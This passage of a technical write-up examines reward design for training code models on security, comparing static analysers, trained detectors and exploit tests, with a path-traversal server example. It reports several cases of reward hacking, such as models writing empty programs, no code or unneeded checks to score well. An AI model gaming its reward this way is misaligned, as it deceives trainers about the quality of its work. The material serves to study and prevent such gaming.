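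This mistake can cause training to reward broken code. With the weights and partial credit in *SecureCodeRL*, a program with a syntax error earns 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 if the grader treats it as clean. A program that runs but prints a wrong answer, and gets a security score S of 0 because it calls `eval`, earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, so training would reinforce the syntax error over the working program with the wrong answer. A valid program that crashes also earns less than 0.40 if S drops below 0.7, which takes only a mild warning.

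A grader can avoid this by giving S only to programs that run. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a reward of −1 to any program that doesn't run. They had already found that a model rewarded only on an analyser's verdict learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain nothing to flag.

### How often the score would vary

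If a share *p* of programs has a warning and the programs are independent, the chance that at least one program in a group of eight has a warning is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 26 per cent at DeepSeek-6.7B's rate of 3.7 per cent and 2.4 per cent at StarCoder2-7B's rate of 0.3 per cent.

But programs for the same problem aren't independent. `eval` is a natural choice for some problems, such as those whose input is an arithmetic expression, but not for most. Flags cluster in a few groups as a result, so fewer groups contain one than if the programs were independent. In the extreme case, the model uses `eval` in all eight programs for 3.7 per cent of the problems and nowhere else, and S doesn't vary within any group. The 26 per cent is therefore an upper limit for that rate.

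A flag is also most useful when it distinguishes between two working programs, but these models seldom wrote working programs. The last column below estimates how many groups would contain a clean program and a flagged program that both pass all the tests, assuming flags are equally common among passing and failing programs.

| Model | Passed all tests | Flagged | Groups with a flagged program | Groups whose passing programs differ |
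|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 14.3% | 3.7% | 26% | 2.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7.6% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.4% | less than 0.01% |

Newer models solve far more contest problems, which raises the figure in the last column. For a model with warnings in 3.7 per cent of its programs, that figure would be about 10 per cent if it passed three times in eight, and close to 26 per cent if it passed nearly every time.

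Even when S varies, it may have little influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very large groups, the correlation between one part of the reward and the advantage depends on how much that part varies. If the parts are unrelated, the correlation is the part's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For a model that passes three times in eight, with weights of 0.6 on F and 0.4 on S, the correlation for S is about 0.25 if 3.7 per cent of programs have a warning and 0.08 if 0.3 per cent do. The correlation for F is at least 0.97 in both cases.

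In their experiments, training could end up improving only the reward that varied more. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and in one example the model wrote English, which scored well on readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. On contest problems, the test score varies more than the security score, so training tends to neglect security.

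### What harmless alarms teach

Nobody gains anything by attacking a contest program, so almost no security warning about one points to a real risk of harm. A reward based on these warnings can still change how the model writes code, and Bandit's rules give an idea of what it would learn.

Bandit's *blacklist_calls* flags `eval` and suggests a safer function that accepts only plain data. Avoiding `eval` is a good habit to carry over to other programs. Bandit also flags Python's ordinary random number functions, because an attacker might predict their output. A contest program that picks elements with `random.choice` to avoid a slow case would get this warning. A Python version of neal's repair for hash tables would also get it if it drew its random number with `random.randrange`, even though the repair makes a program harder to attack.

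Bandit's *B101* rule warns about every `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Python removes `assert` statements in optimised mode, so a login check written as one could be skipped. In a contest program, an `assert` normally just documents what the programmer believes about the data, so penalising it would teach the model to leave out a harmless check.

The clearest case is a rule, since removed from Bandit, that rated `input()` as high severity because in Python 2 the function ran the text it read as code. In Python 3 it doesn't. A grader that still applied the rule to Python 3 would flag the correct Backspace program but not the same program rewritten to read from `sys.stdin`, so the model would learn to prefer one safe way of reading text to another.

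Which warnings affect the reward therefore depends on the grader's severity threshold. Bandit rates its warnings about `assert` and random numbers as low severity and its warning about `eval` as medium. Lunghi and colleagues count only warnings of medium severity or higher, so their threshold would keep the `eval` warning in the reward and exclude the other two.

There is good evidence that a reward of this kind can teach style on contest problems. Yao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,038 problems selected from APPS. They call this set APPS+, but it differs from the APPS+ in *SecureCodeRL*. In place of a security score, they used MyPy, which checks Python programs for missing or inconsistent type information, such as a function that doesn't declare what it returns. The results are percentages of 519 test problems.

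| Training reward | Passed the tests | No MyPy warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Tests and MyPy | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

Adding the second score greatly changed how the model wrote programs, without reducing how many were correct. The score had many differences to act on: 15.8 per cent of programs were free of warnings, so about three-quarters of groups of eight would contain programs both with and without warnings if the programs were independent. A security score could also influence the model, but programs written for contest problems lack that variety in security. Yao and colleagues used other tasks when they trained for security.

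There is only weak evidence that training a model to avoid harmless warnings makes its code safer elsewhere. Lunghi and colleagues tested three models on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions. In all 12 comparisons, methods that used the analysers' warnings produced significantly more programs that worked and raised no warnings. The researchers also used an independent language model as a judge, having compared its verdicts with those of two engineers. By its verdicts, the number of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only 2 of the 12 comparisons.

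A warning was weak evidence that a program was insecure. Among working programs on RiskyPy, 48 to 61 per cent of the flagged ones were insecure, depending on the model, compared with 46 to 58 per cent of all working programs. These methods guide a model while it writes and don't retrain it, so the figures don't predict the result of a training run. But the tasks favoured analysers, and the share of warnings that point to real harm must be lower on contest problems.

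### A check to run before training

Before training, a developer can find out how often a security score would matter by generating groups of answers with the starting model and scoring them.

1. Draw a few hundred tasks at random from the corpus, after applying the filters planned for training.
2. Generate as many programs per task as the training run will use, with the same prompt and settings.
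3. Run the grader and the analyser on every program. Record programs that the analyser can't parse as "not analysed", never as clean.
4. Count the groups in which S differs among the programs that pass the tests.
5. Read the flagged programs in those groups and note who could be harmed. Count the groups again, leaving out the harmless alarms.

The count in step 4 takes a few lines of Python:

```python
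def security_varies(group):
    scores = {p.security for p in group if p.passed}
    return len(scores) > 1

share = sum(security_varies(g) for g in groups) / len(groups)
```

The function uses only passing programs because the score is meant to make the model choose the secure one of two working programs. Differences among failing programs also change the advantages, as the last column of the first table shows, but they only determine which wrong programs training discourages most.

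Suppose a trainer generates a group of eight programs for each of 500 contest problems, and the security score S varies among the passing programs in 13 groups. That is 2.6 per cent of the groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. With 128 problems per training step, the model would learn something from S in about three groups per step. If the trainer then reads the flagged programs and finds only false alarms in 12 of the 13 groups, just one group in 500 contains a real weakness, or about one every four steps. Training on S would then mostly teach the model to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms.

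If S varies in none of the 500 groups, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the share of groups in which it varies. The trainer can then leave out the security score and avoid running the analyser on every program.

The share can rise during training as the model solves more problems and groups contain more passing programs. It can fall once the model has learned to avoid the flagged calls, as Yao and colleagues observed when their analyser's reward levelled off before the test reward did. A trainer who keeps the score should log this share at every step alongside the mean of S, because the mean can be close to 1 either when the model has learned to write secure code or when the tasks never gave it an opportunity to write insecure code.

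## Choosing tasks and checks that a security reward can act on

When the security score is the same for every program, as in the small evaluation in *SecureCodeRL*, a trainer has to change the tasks, the check or both. The task must let an untrusted person reach the program, and the check must detect whether an attack works. The reward must also not favor programs that are secure only because they do nothing.

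### Finding tasks with an attack surface

Taking tasks from an existing corpus requires the least work. A language model can pick out the tasks with possible security weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KodCode for SecPI. These tasks usually come with functional tests, but they are scarce, and many are easy.

A second source is code with known flaws. Public datasets contain thousands of vulnerable functions taken from real projects, but not the requests that would lead someone to write them. Three projects use a language model to write the missing requests.

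*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SecCoderX. For each vulnerable function, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests several projects in which similar code could occur. An unsafe database query, for example, might belong to a login service, an administration page or a reporting tool. For each project, the model then writes a task that is likely to lead to the same flaw. The resulting 24,000 tasks span five programming languages and cover 24 types of weakness.

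*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) collected about 92,000 pieces of code and kept the 7,288 in which an analyser confirmed a flaw. DeepSeek-R1 turned these into 69,000 prompts. Some describe a program to write, some give the harmless start of a program that is risky to complete, and some ask for changes to vulnerable code. Some prompts also explicitly require an unsafe method, so a model can follow them only by writing insecure code.

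Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, made 2,500 tasks from vulnerable C and C++ code for their method, SRCode. The tasks include finding flaws, repairing them and writing secure programs.

Tasks made this way have an attack surface by design, but they usually lack functional tests. Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write tests for so many different tasks.

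The third option is to wrap an algorithmic task in a service. Wang and colleagues did this with their flagged KodCode tasks because the models they trained could barely handle the format of BaxBench, the benchmark of complete web servers. GPT-4o chose the tasks that didn't depend on a particular programming language, described a server that would solve each one, and wrote tests for it. Combining each of the 484 resulting server specifications with 14 web frameworks gave 6,776 tasks.

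Before the security training began, Wang and colleagues used the tests to select working answers for the models to imitate. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so a server that let strangers read any file could pass as easily as a secure one. Wrapping a task creates an attack surface, but the trainer still has to add an attack to test it.

Wrapping can also produce many tasks with the same security problem. If a trainer turns 1,000 contest problems into servers that save their answer under a file name the user chooses, the algorithms differ but the weakness is always path traversal. Using the 14 frameworks varies how the servers are written but not what an attacker might try.

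Even on a task with an attack surface, a security reward teaches nothing if the model always makes the same mistake. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that almost all models, old and new, leave nearly all their working programs open to log injection, in which an attacker adds forged entries to a log. Path traversal is a more promising target for training. Among the newest models, only the OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships improved strongly, and the others still left at least half of their working programs insecure.

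If a group contains eight working programs, each independently insecure with probability *v*, the chance that it contains both secure and insecure programs is 1 − *v*⁸ − (1 − *v*)⁸. This is 99 per cent if *v* is 0.5, but only 15 per cent if *v* is 0.98. If a model almost never avoids a weakness, a trainer can first teach it the secure method by imitation. Liu and colleagues did this before reinforcement learning because the reward alone was ineffective in a preliminary experiment.

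### Static analysis

The static analyser that Yao and colleagues built for their method, REAL, traces how data moves through a program. It marks where user input enters and where that input could do damage, such as in a database call. It reports a flaw if a path connects the two without a recognised safeguard.

A static analyser can check any number of tasks without separate tests for each, but it may take a long time to start. Liu and colleagues found it unacceptably slow to start the analyser separately for every program, so they packed many programs into one mock project and could then analyse thousands in less than a minute with Amazon's CodeGuru. Wu and colleagues decided against static analysers because they are slow, cover only some weaknesses and often need a complete program that compiles. Batching largely solves the speed problem, at least for Python.

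The typical error is to judge code by how it looks instead of what it does. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the analyser CodeQL, which has a rule against weak checks of web addresses. A program with a weak check might accept any address that contains `example.com`, including `evil.com/?example.com`. The rule catches some versions of this mistake but misses others that differ only slightly, and it also flags a secure program.

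A static analyser can miss more flaws than it detects. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of programs written by GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18 per cent of programs and people found it in 74 per cent.

### A trained detector

A language model can also learn to recognise vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a detector, first on labelled examples with explanations by GPT-4.1, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. During code training, the detector receives each program and the type of weakness that the task is likely to provoke, so it doesn't have to search for every possible flaw.

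The detector works on incomplete programs and in several languages, but it requires running an 8-billion-parameter model on every program. Across four benchmarks, it found 81 per cent of the vulnerable programs, and 59 per cent of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. If half of the programs in those benchmarks were vulnerable, it would also have flagged about 56 per cent of the secure ones. A reward based on its verdicts is noisy, although the errors may partly cancel over many tasks. But if the detector consistently favours code written in a certain style, the model being trained can learn that style instead of learning to write secure code.

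### Tests that attempt an attack

An exploit test runs the program, attacks it and checks the outcome. CWEval uses such tests for 31 types of weakness across five languages, and most of its tasks require writing a single function. The tests check for the effect each attack would have. They set a time limit to detect programs that an attacker can keep busy, use AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors, and inspect the database to see whether an injected command changed it.

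Each CWEval task also has at least two reference programs. The secure one passes all the tests, while the insecure one passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. This shows that the security tests detect a real difference, and that a programmer can remove the weakness without losing any required function. The task text describes a risky operation, such as opening a requested file, but doesn't mention security, so the model has to recognise the danger itself.

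Peng and colleagues test each program for both function and security because separate benchmarks can hide a serious loss of function. They tested a version of CodeLlama-7B that other researchers had trained for security. The original evaluation used separate tasks for function and security, and there the model's code was much more secure and worked as well as before. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8 to 15.4 per cent, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8 to 7.4 per cent. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

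*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to complete web servers. A model must implement each of 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. The grader starts the server in a container, sends it ordinary requests, and then attacks it. Since the tests use only the server's web interface, the same ones work for every framework and language. For some attacks, the grader then checks inside the container, for example to see whether the database stores passwords in readable form.

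A successful attack proves the server is insecure, so false alarms are rare if the test itself is right. Tests more typically err by missing a flaw, because they cover only the attacks someone thought of. Attacks can also damage the grader's machine. Wang and colleagues left out one CWEval task because its test often used up all the memory and crashed the container.

Writing the attacks takes the most effort. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BaxBench scenario takes an expert about three hours to write.

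### Guarding against code that does nothing

An empty program contains no flaw, so all three kinds of check can accept it. The four training methods prevent this in different ways.

| Method | Tasks for reinforcement learning | What protects function | What checks security |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | 994 | Tests on the same tasks | Static analysis |
| SecCoderX | 24,000 | Similarity to the model's earlier answer | Trained detector |
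| PurpCode | about 143,000 | Tests on other tasks | Static analysis |
| SRCode | Part of 2,500 | No tests, only a general reward model | A larger language model |

**REAL** uses the reward R = *a*F + *b*S, where F is the share of tests passed, S is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and the weights *a* and *b* add up to 1. For security, Yao and colleagues used 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+, an extended security benchmark, and 339 from SafeSQL, a set of database tasks that they generated with GPT-4.1. They also trained separate models with only one of the two reward terms. The table gives percentages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SafeSQL.

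| Training reward | Passed the tests | No warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Analyser only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Tests and analyser | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

Training on the tests alone made the model much better at retrieving the right data, but nearly all its programs now triggered a warning. The two smaller models that Yao and colleagues trained changed in the same way. Functional tests can therefore lead a model to write less secure code when the tasks have an attack surface. Adding the analyser prevented this with almost no loss of function. On SecCodePLT+, the share of programs that met both criteria rose from 11.0 to 61.6 per cent.

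REAL's weakest point is that the same analyser supplies both the training reward and the final security score, so a score of 100 per cent means only that every program passed the analyser's checks. Yao and colleagues also trained a model with security tests in place of the analyser. The analyser-trained model scored higher on security, but the same analyser scored both models. The analyser-trained model also passed more functional tests on SecCodePLT+ (75.6 against 63.4 per cent), and that advantage doesn't depend on the analyser's scoring.

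**SecCoderX** has no functional tests, so it compares each program with the answer that the model gave before training:

R = A + V + L + V × L × (1 + T)

- A is 1 if the answer is in a marked code block.
- V is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise.
- L is 1 if the program is at most 30 per cent shorter or 50 per cent longer than the earlier answer, −0.5 if it is between 30 and 50 per cent shorter, and −2 otherwise.
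- T runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two syntax trees are, meaning the structure of the programs without the names of variables.

The product rewards a secure program much more if it resembles the earlier answer, and penalises an empty program. On CWEval, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that were secure rose from 33.6 to 38.7 per cent, but the average share of functional tests passed fell from 60.2 to 56.1 per cent. A combined score, which counts passed tests only for secure programs, rose from 32.9 to 34.3 per cent. The gain was larger on CyberSecEval, another security benchmark (32.0 to 37.3 per cent), but a language model judged whether those programs worked.

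Similarity is a poor substitute for tests, because a program that repeats a mistake in the earlier answer can earn full marks. The length limit can also penalize a good repair. The short version of `read_report` has two lines, and the careful version has five. If the model's earlier answer was the short version, repeating it earns 2 points. The careful version is 150 per cent longer, so L is −2 and the reward is −3 or less. The limit matters less for longer programs, because a few extra lines are a small share of their length.

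**PurpCode** mixes tasks with different checks. Its reinforcement learning uses 78,000 security prompts, 46,000 ordinary coding tasks, 11,000 questions about security and 8,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. On a security prompt, the reward is

- 1 if the answer contains code and CodeGuru finds no flaw of medium or higher severity,
- 0.8 if the model refuses and writes no code,
- 0 if the code is vulnerable.

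On an ordinary coding task, the reward is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues added the condition about code after finding that models learned to write no code. They kept the 0.8 for refusals because the model should decline some requests, and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

They also adjust how many prompts each step uses. If only half of the groups in the last step had differing rewards, the next step starts with twice as many prompts. This helps when groups with differing rewards are fairly common. If a security score varied in 2.6 per cent of groups, as in the earlier example with 500 contest problems, a trainer would need about 4,900 prompts per step to get 128 such groups.

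The weakest point is that no test checks whether the programs written for the security prompts work. For a 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the share of secure programs from 54.7 to 98.4 per cent on CodeLMSec, a benchmark that checks only security. On the Python tasks in CWEval, which also require working code, the model scored 52 per cent before and after reinforcement learning. All the published scores on that subset are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests it has only 25 tasks, so a small gain might not have shown up. Results on general coding tests changed little over the whole training, rising on one benchmark and falling on another.

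**SRCode** rewards individual tokens as well as whole programs. After a model writes a program, a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, marks the tokens that make it secure, such as those in a check of an array's bounds. Each token *t* then receives

r(*t*) = r₀(*t*) + 0.2 (if *t* is marked) + G/*n* (if the program is vulnerable)

Here r₀ comes from a general reward model, G is a negative number that depends on the number and severity of flaws, and *n* is the number of tokens in the program. The aim is to show the model which part of a long program made it secure.

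Training that included token rewards raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on CWEval from 28.9 to 38.5 per cent on the C and C++ tasks, and from 45.0 to 54.2 per cent on the Python tasks. A program must both work and be secure to count. The token rewards seem to matter, because the same training without them reached 30.8 per cent on the C and C++ tasks, less than the 32.7 per cent from imitation alone.

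The weakest point is the dependence on the larger model's judgement, which no test corrects. The rewards may also be unbalanced. Quan and colleagues limit the negative reward to 0.2. If this limit applies to the whole program, a program with ten marked tokens gains 2 points but loses at most 0.2 for a serious flaw elsewhere. A model could then earn more by adding unnecessary checks than by removing the flaw.

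### From a sorting problem to an upload endpoint

A simple contest problem is to read some integers and print them in increasing order. A trainer can give this problem an attack surface by turning it into a web server with one endpoint, an address to which users send requests. The task text could be: "Write a web server in Python with Flask. A visitor uploads numbers and a file name to `/upload`. Sort the numbers, save them under that name in `/srv/lists`, and return them."

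A model might write this:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)
LISTS = Path("/srv/lists")

@app.post("/upload")
def upload():
    numbers = sorted(request.form["numbers"].split(), key=int)
    result = " ".join(numbers)
    (LISTS / request.form["name"]).write_text(result)
    return result
```

The program sorts correctly, but a visitor can choose the name `../settings.txt` and overwrite a file outside the folder. A careful version imports `abort` from Flask and checks the path first:

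```python
@app.post("/upload")
def upload():
    path = (LISTS / request.form["name"]).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(LISTS):
        abort(400)
    numbers = sorted(request.form["numbers"].split(), key=int)
    result = " ".join(numbers)
    path.write_text(result)
    return result
```

The grader has two functional tests. The first uploads `3 1 2` as `a.txt` and checks that the answer and the saved file contain `1 2 3`. The second uploads `10 9` as `b.txt` and checks for `9 10`.

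For the security test, the grader writes random text to `/srv/settings.txt`, uploads the number 5 under the name `../settings.txt`, and checks whether the random text is still there. The server must have permission to change that file, or the attack would fail against every program and the security score would again be constant.

The two versions above can serve as the reference programs that CWEval requires. Suppose the model also writes a third program that checks the path but sorts the numbers as text, and a fourth that starts a server without any endpoint.

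| Program | `3 1 2` | `10 9` | Attack blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | pass | pass | yes |
| Unchecked path | pass | pass | no |
| Sorts as text | pass | fail | yes |
| Empty server | fail | fail | yes |

The next table shows the rewards under different rules, assuming that each method's security check is correct. For REAL, both weights are 0.5. For SecCoderX, the earlier answer is the program with the unchecked path, and the syntax-tree similarity is 0.8 for the two programs with a path check and 0.2 for the empty server.

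| Program | Functional tests only | REAL | SecCoderX | PurpCode | All three tests must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 7.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Unchecked path | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorts as text | 0 | 0.75 | 7.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty server | 0 | 0.5 | −3.8 | 1 | 0 |

With functional tests only, the careful and unchecked versions get the same reward. REAL's average puts the careful version first, but the empty server gets the same score as the working program with the security flaw. SecCoderX penalises the empty server but doesn't detect that the third program sorts incorrectly. PurpCode gives full marks to both the empty server and the third program, because each contains code with no security flaw, and relies on its other tasks to keep the model useful.

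Requiring all three tests to pass rewards only the careful version, but a group in which no program passes all three provides no signal. A little partial credit can help. If a working but insecure program gets 0.1, its adjustment in this group is −0.42, so training still discourages it, but less than the two programs that don't work (−0.65 each). In a group where no program is both working and secure, the model at least learns to write a working one.

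A real task needs more than one attack in its security tests. As with `read_report`, a program that only rejects names containing `..` can still be attacked with a full path. The trainer should add a second security test that uploads a file named `/srv/settings.txt`, and a functional test with an unusual but valid name, such as `May..June.txt`, to catch programs that reject valid names.

### Open environments with security tests

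Several open collections already combine functional and security tests. SusVibes has 186 repository tasks, and the others in the table use smaller programs or complete servers.

| Collection | Tasks | Programs | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 | Mostly single functions in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python | 31 types of weakness |
| BaxBench | 392 | Web servers in 14 frameworks | 13 types of weakness |
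| AutoBaxBench | 560 | Web servers in the same 14 frameworks, at three levels of difficulty | Attacks written by a language model |

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes another benchmark with both kinds of tests. The benchmark has 307 tasks in Python, C++ and JavaScript, each a function or small program. About half of the tasks in a sample of 59 use a web framework.

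Even fairly strong models still write insecure code on the tasks in these collections, so a security reward could improve them. The same paper cites BaxBench results for Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a working server in 86.2 per cent of cases and a working and secure one in 56.1 per cent, so about a third of its working servers were open to an attack. That share fell to 22 per cent when the prompt included a general reminder to follow good security practice.

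But researchers use these collections to evaluate models, and a model's scores would no longer be fair if it had trained on the same tasks. The collections are also small compared with contest corpora. A trainer is better off using them as patterns for new tasks.

Von Arx and colleagues automated this for BaxBench-style servers, and they released the program along with AutoBaxBench, the 40 scenarios they made with it. Their pipeline works in three steps:

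1. GPT-5 invents a server that would have a clear attack surface if someone implemented it carelessly, and four models write sample solutions.
2. GPT-5 writes functional tests, then repairs the tests and the solutions until at least one solution passes everything. At first it sees only the error logs and not the tests, so that it doesn't adapt a correct solution to a faulty test.
3. GPT-5 lists possible weaknesses and writes an attack for each. It then takes a sample solution and either repairs the weakness or introduces it. The pipeline accepts the attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

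To test for path traversal, the pipeline can hide random text on the server and count the attack as successful only if it retrieves that text, so a program can't pass or fail by accident.

The pipeline generates a new scenario in less than two hours for less than 4 dollars, and a person then spends about 15 minutes checking it. At those rates, 1,000 scenarios would cost under 4,000 dollars and take about 250 hours to check, whereas experts would need about 3,000 hours to write them by hand. The scenarios would still not test for weaknesses that GPT-5 misses, because the pipeline writes attacks only for those GPT-5 lists.
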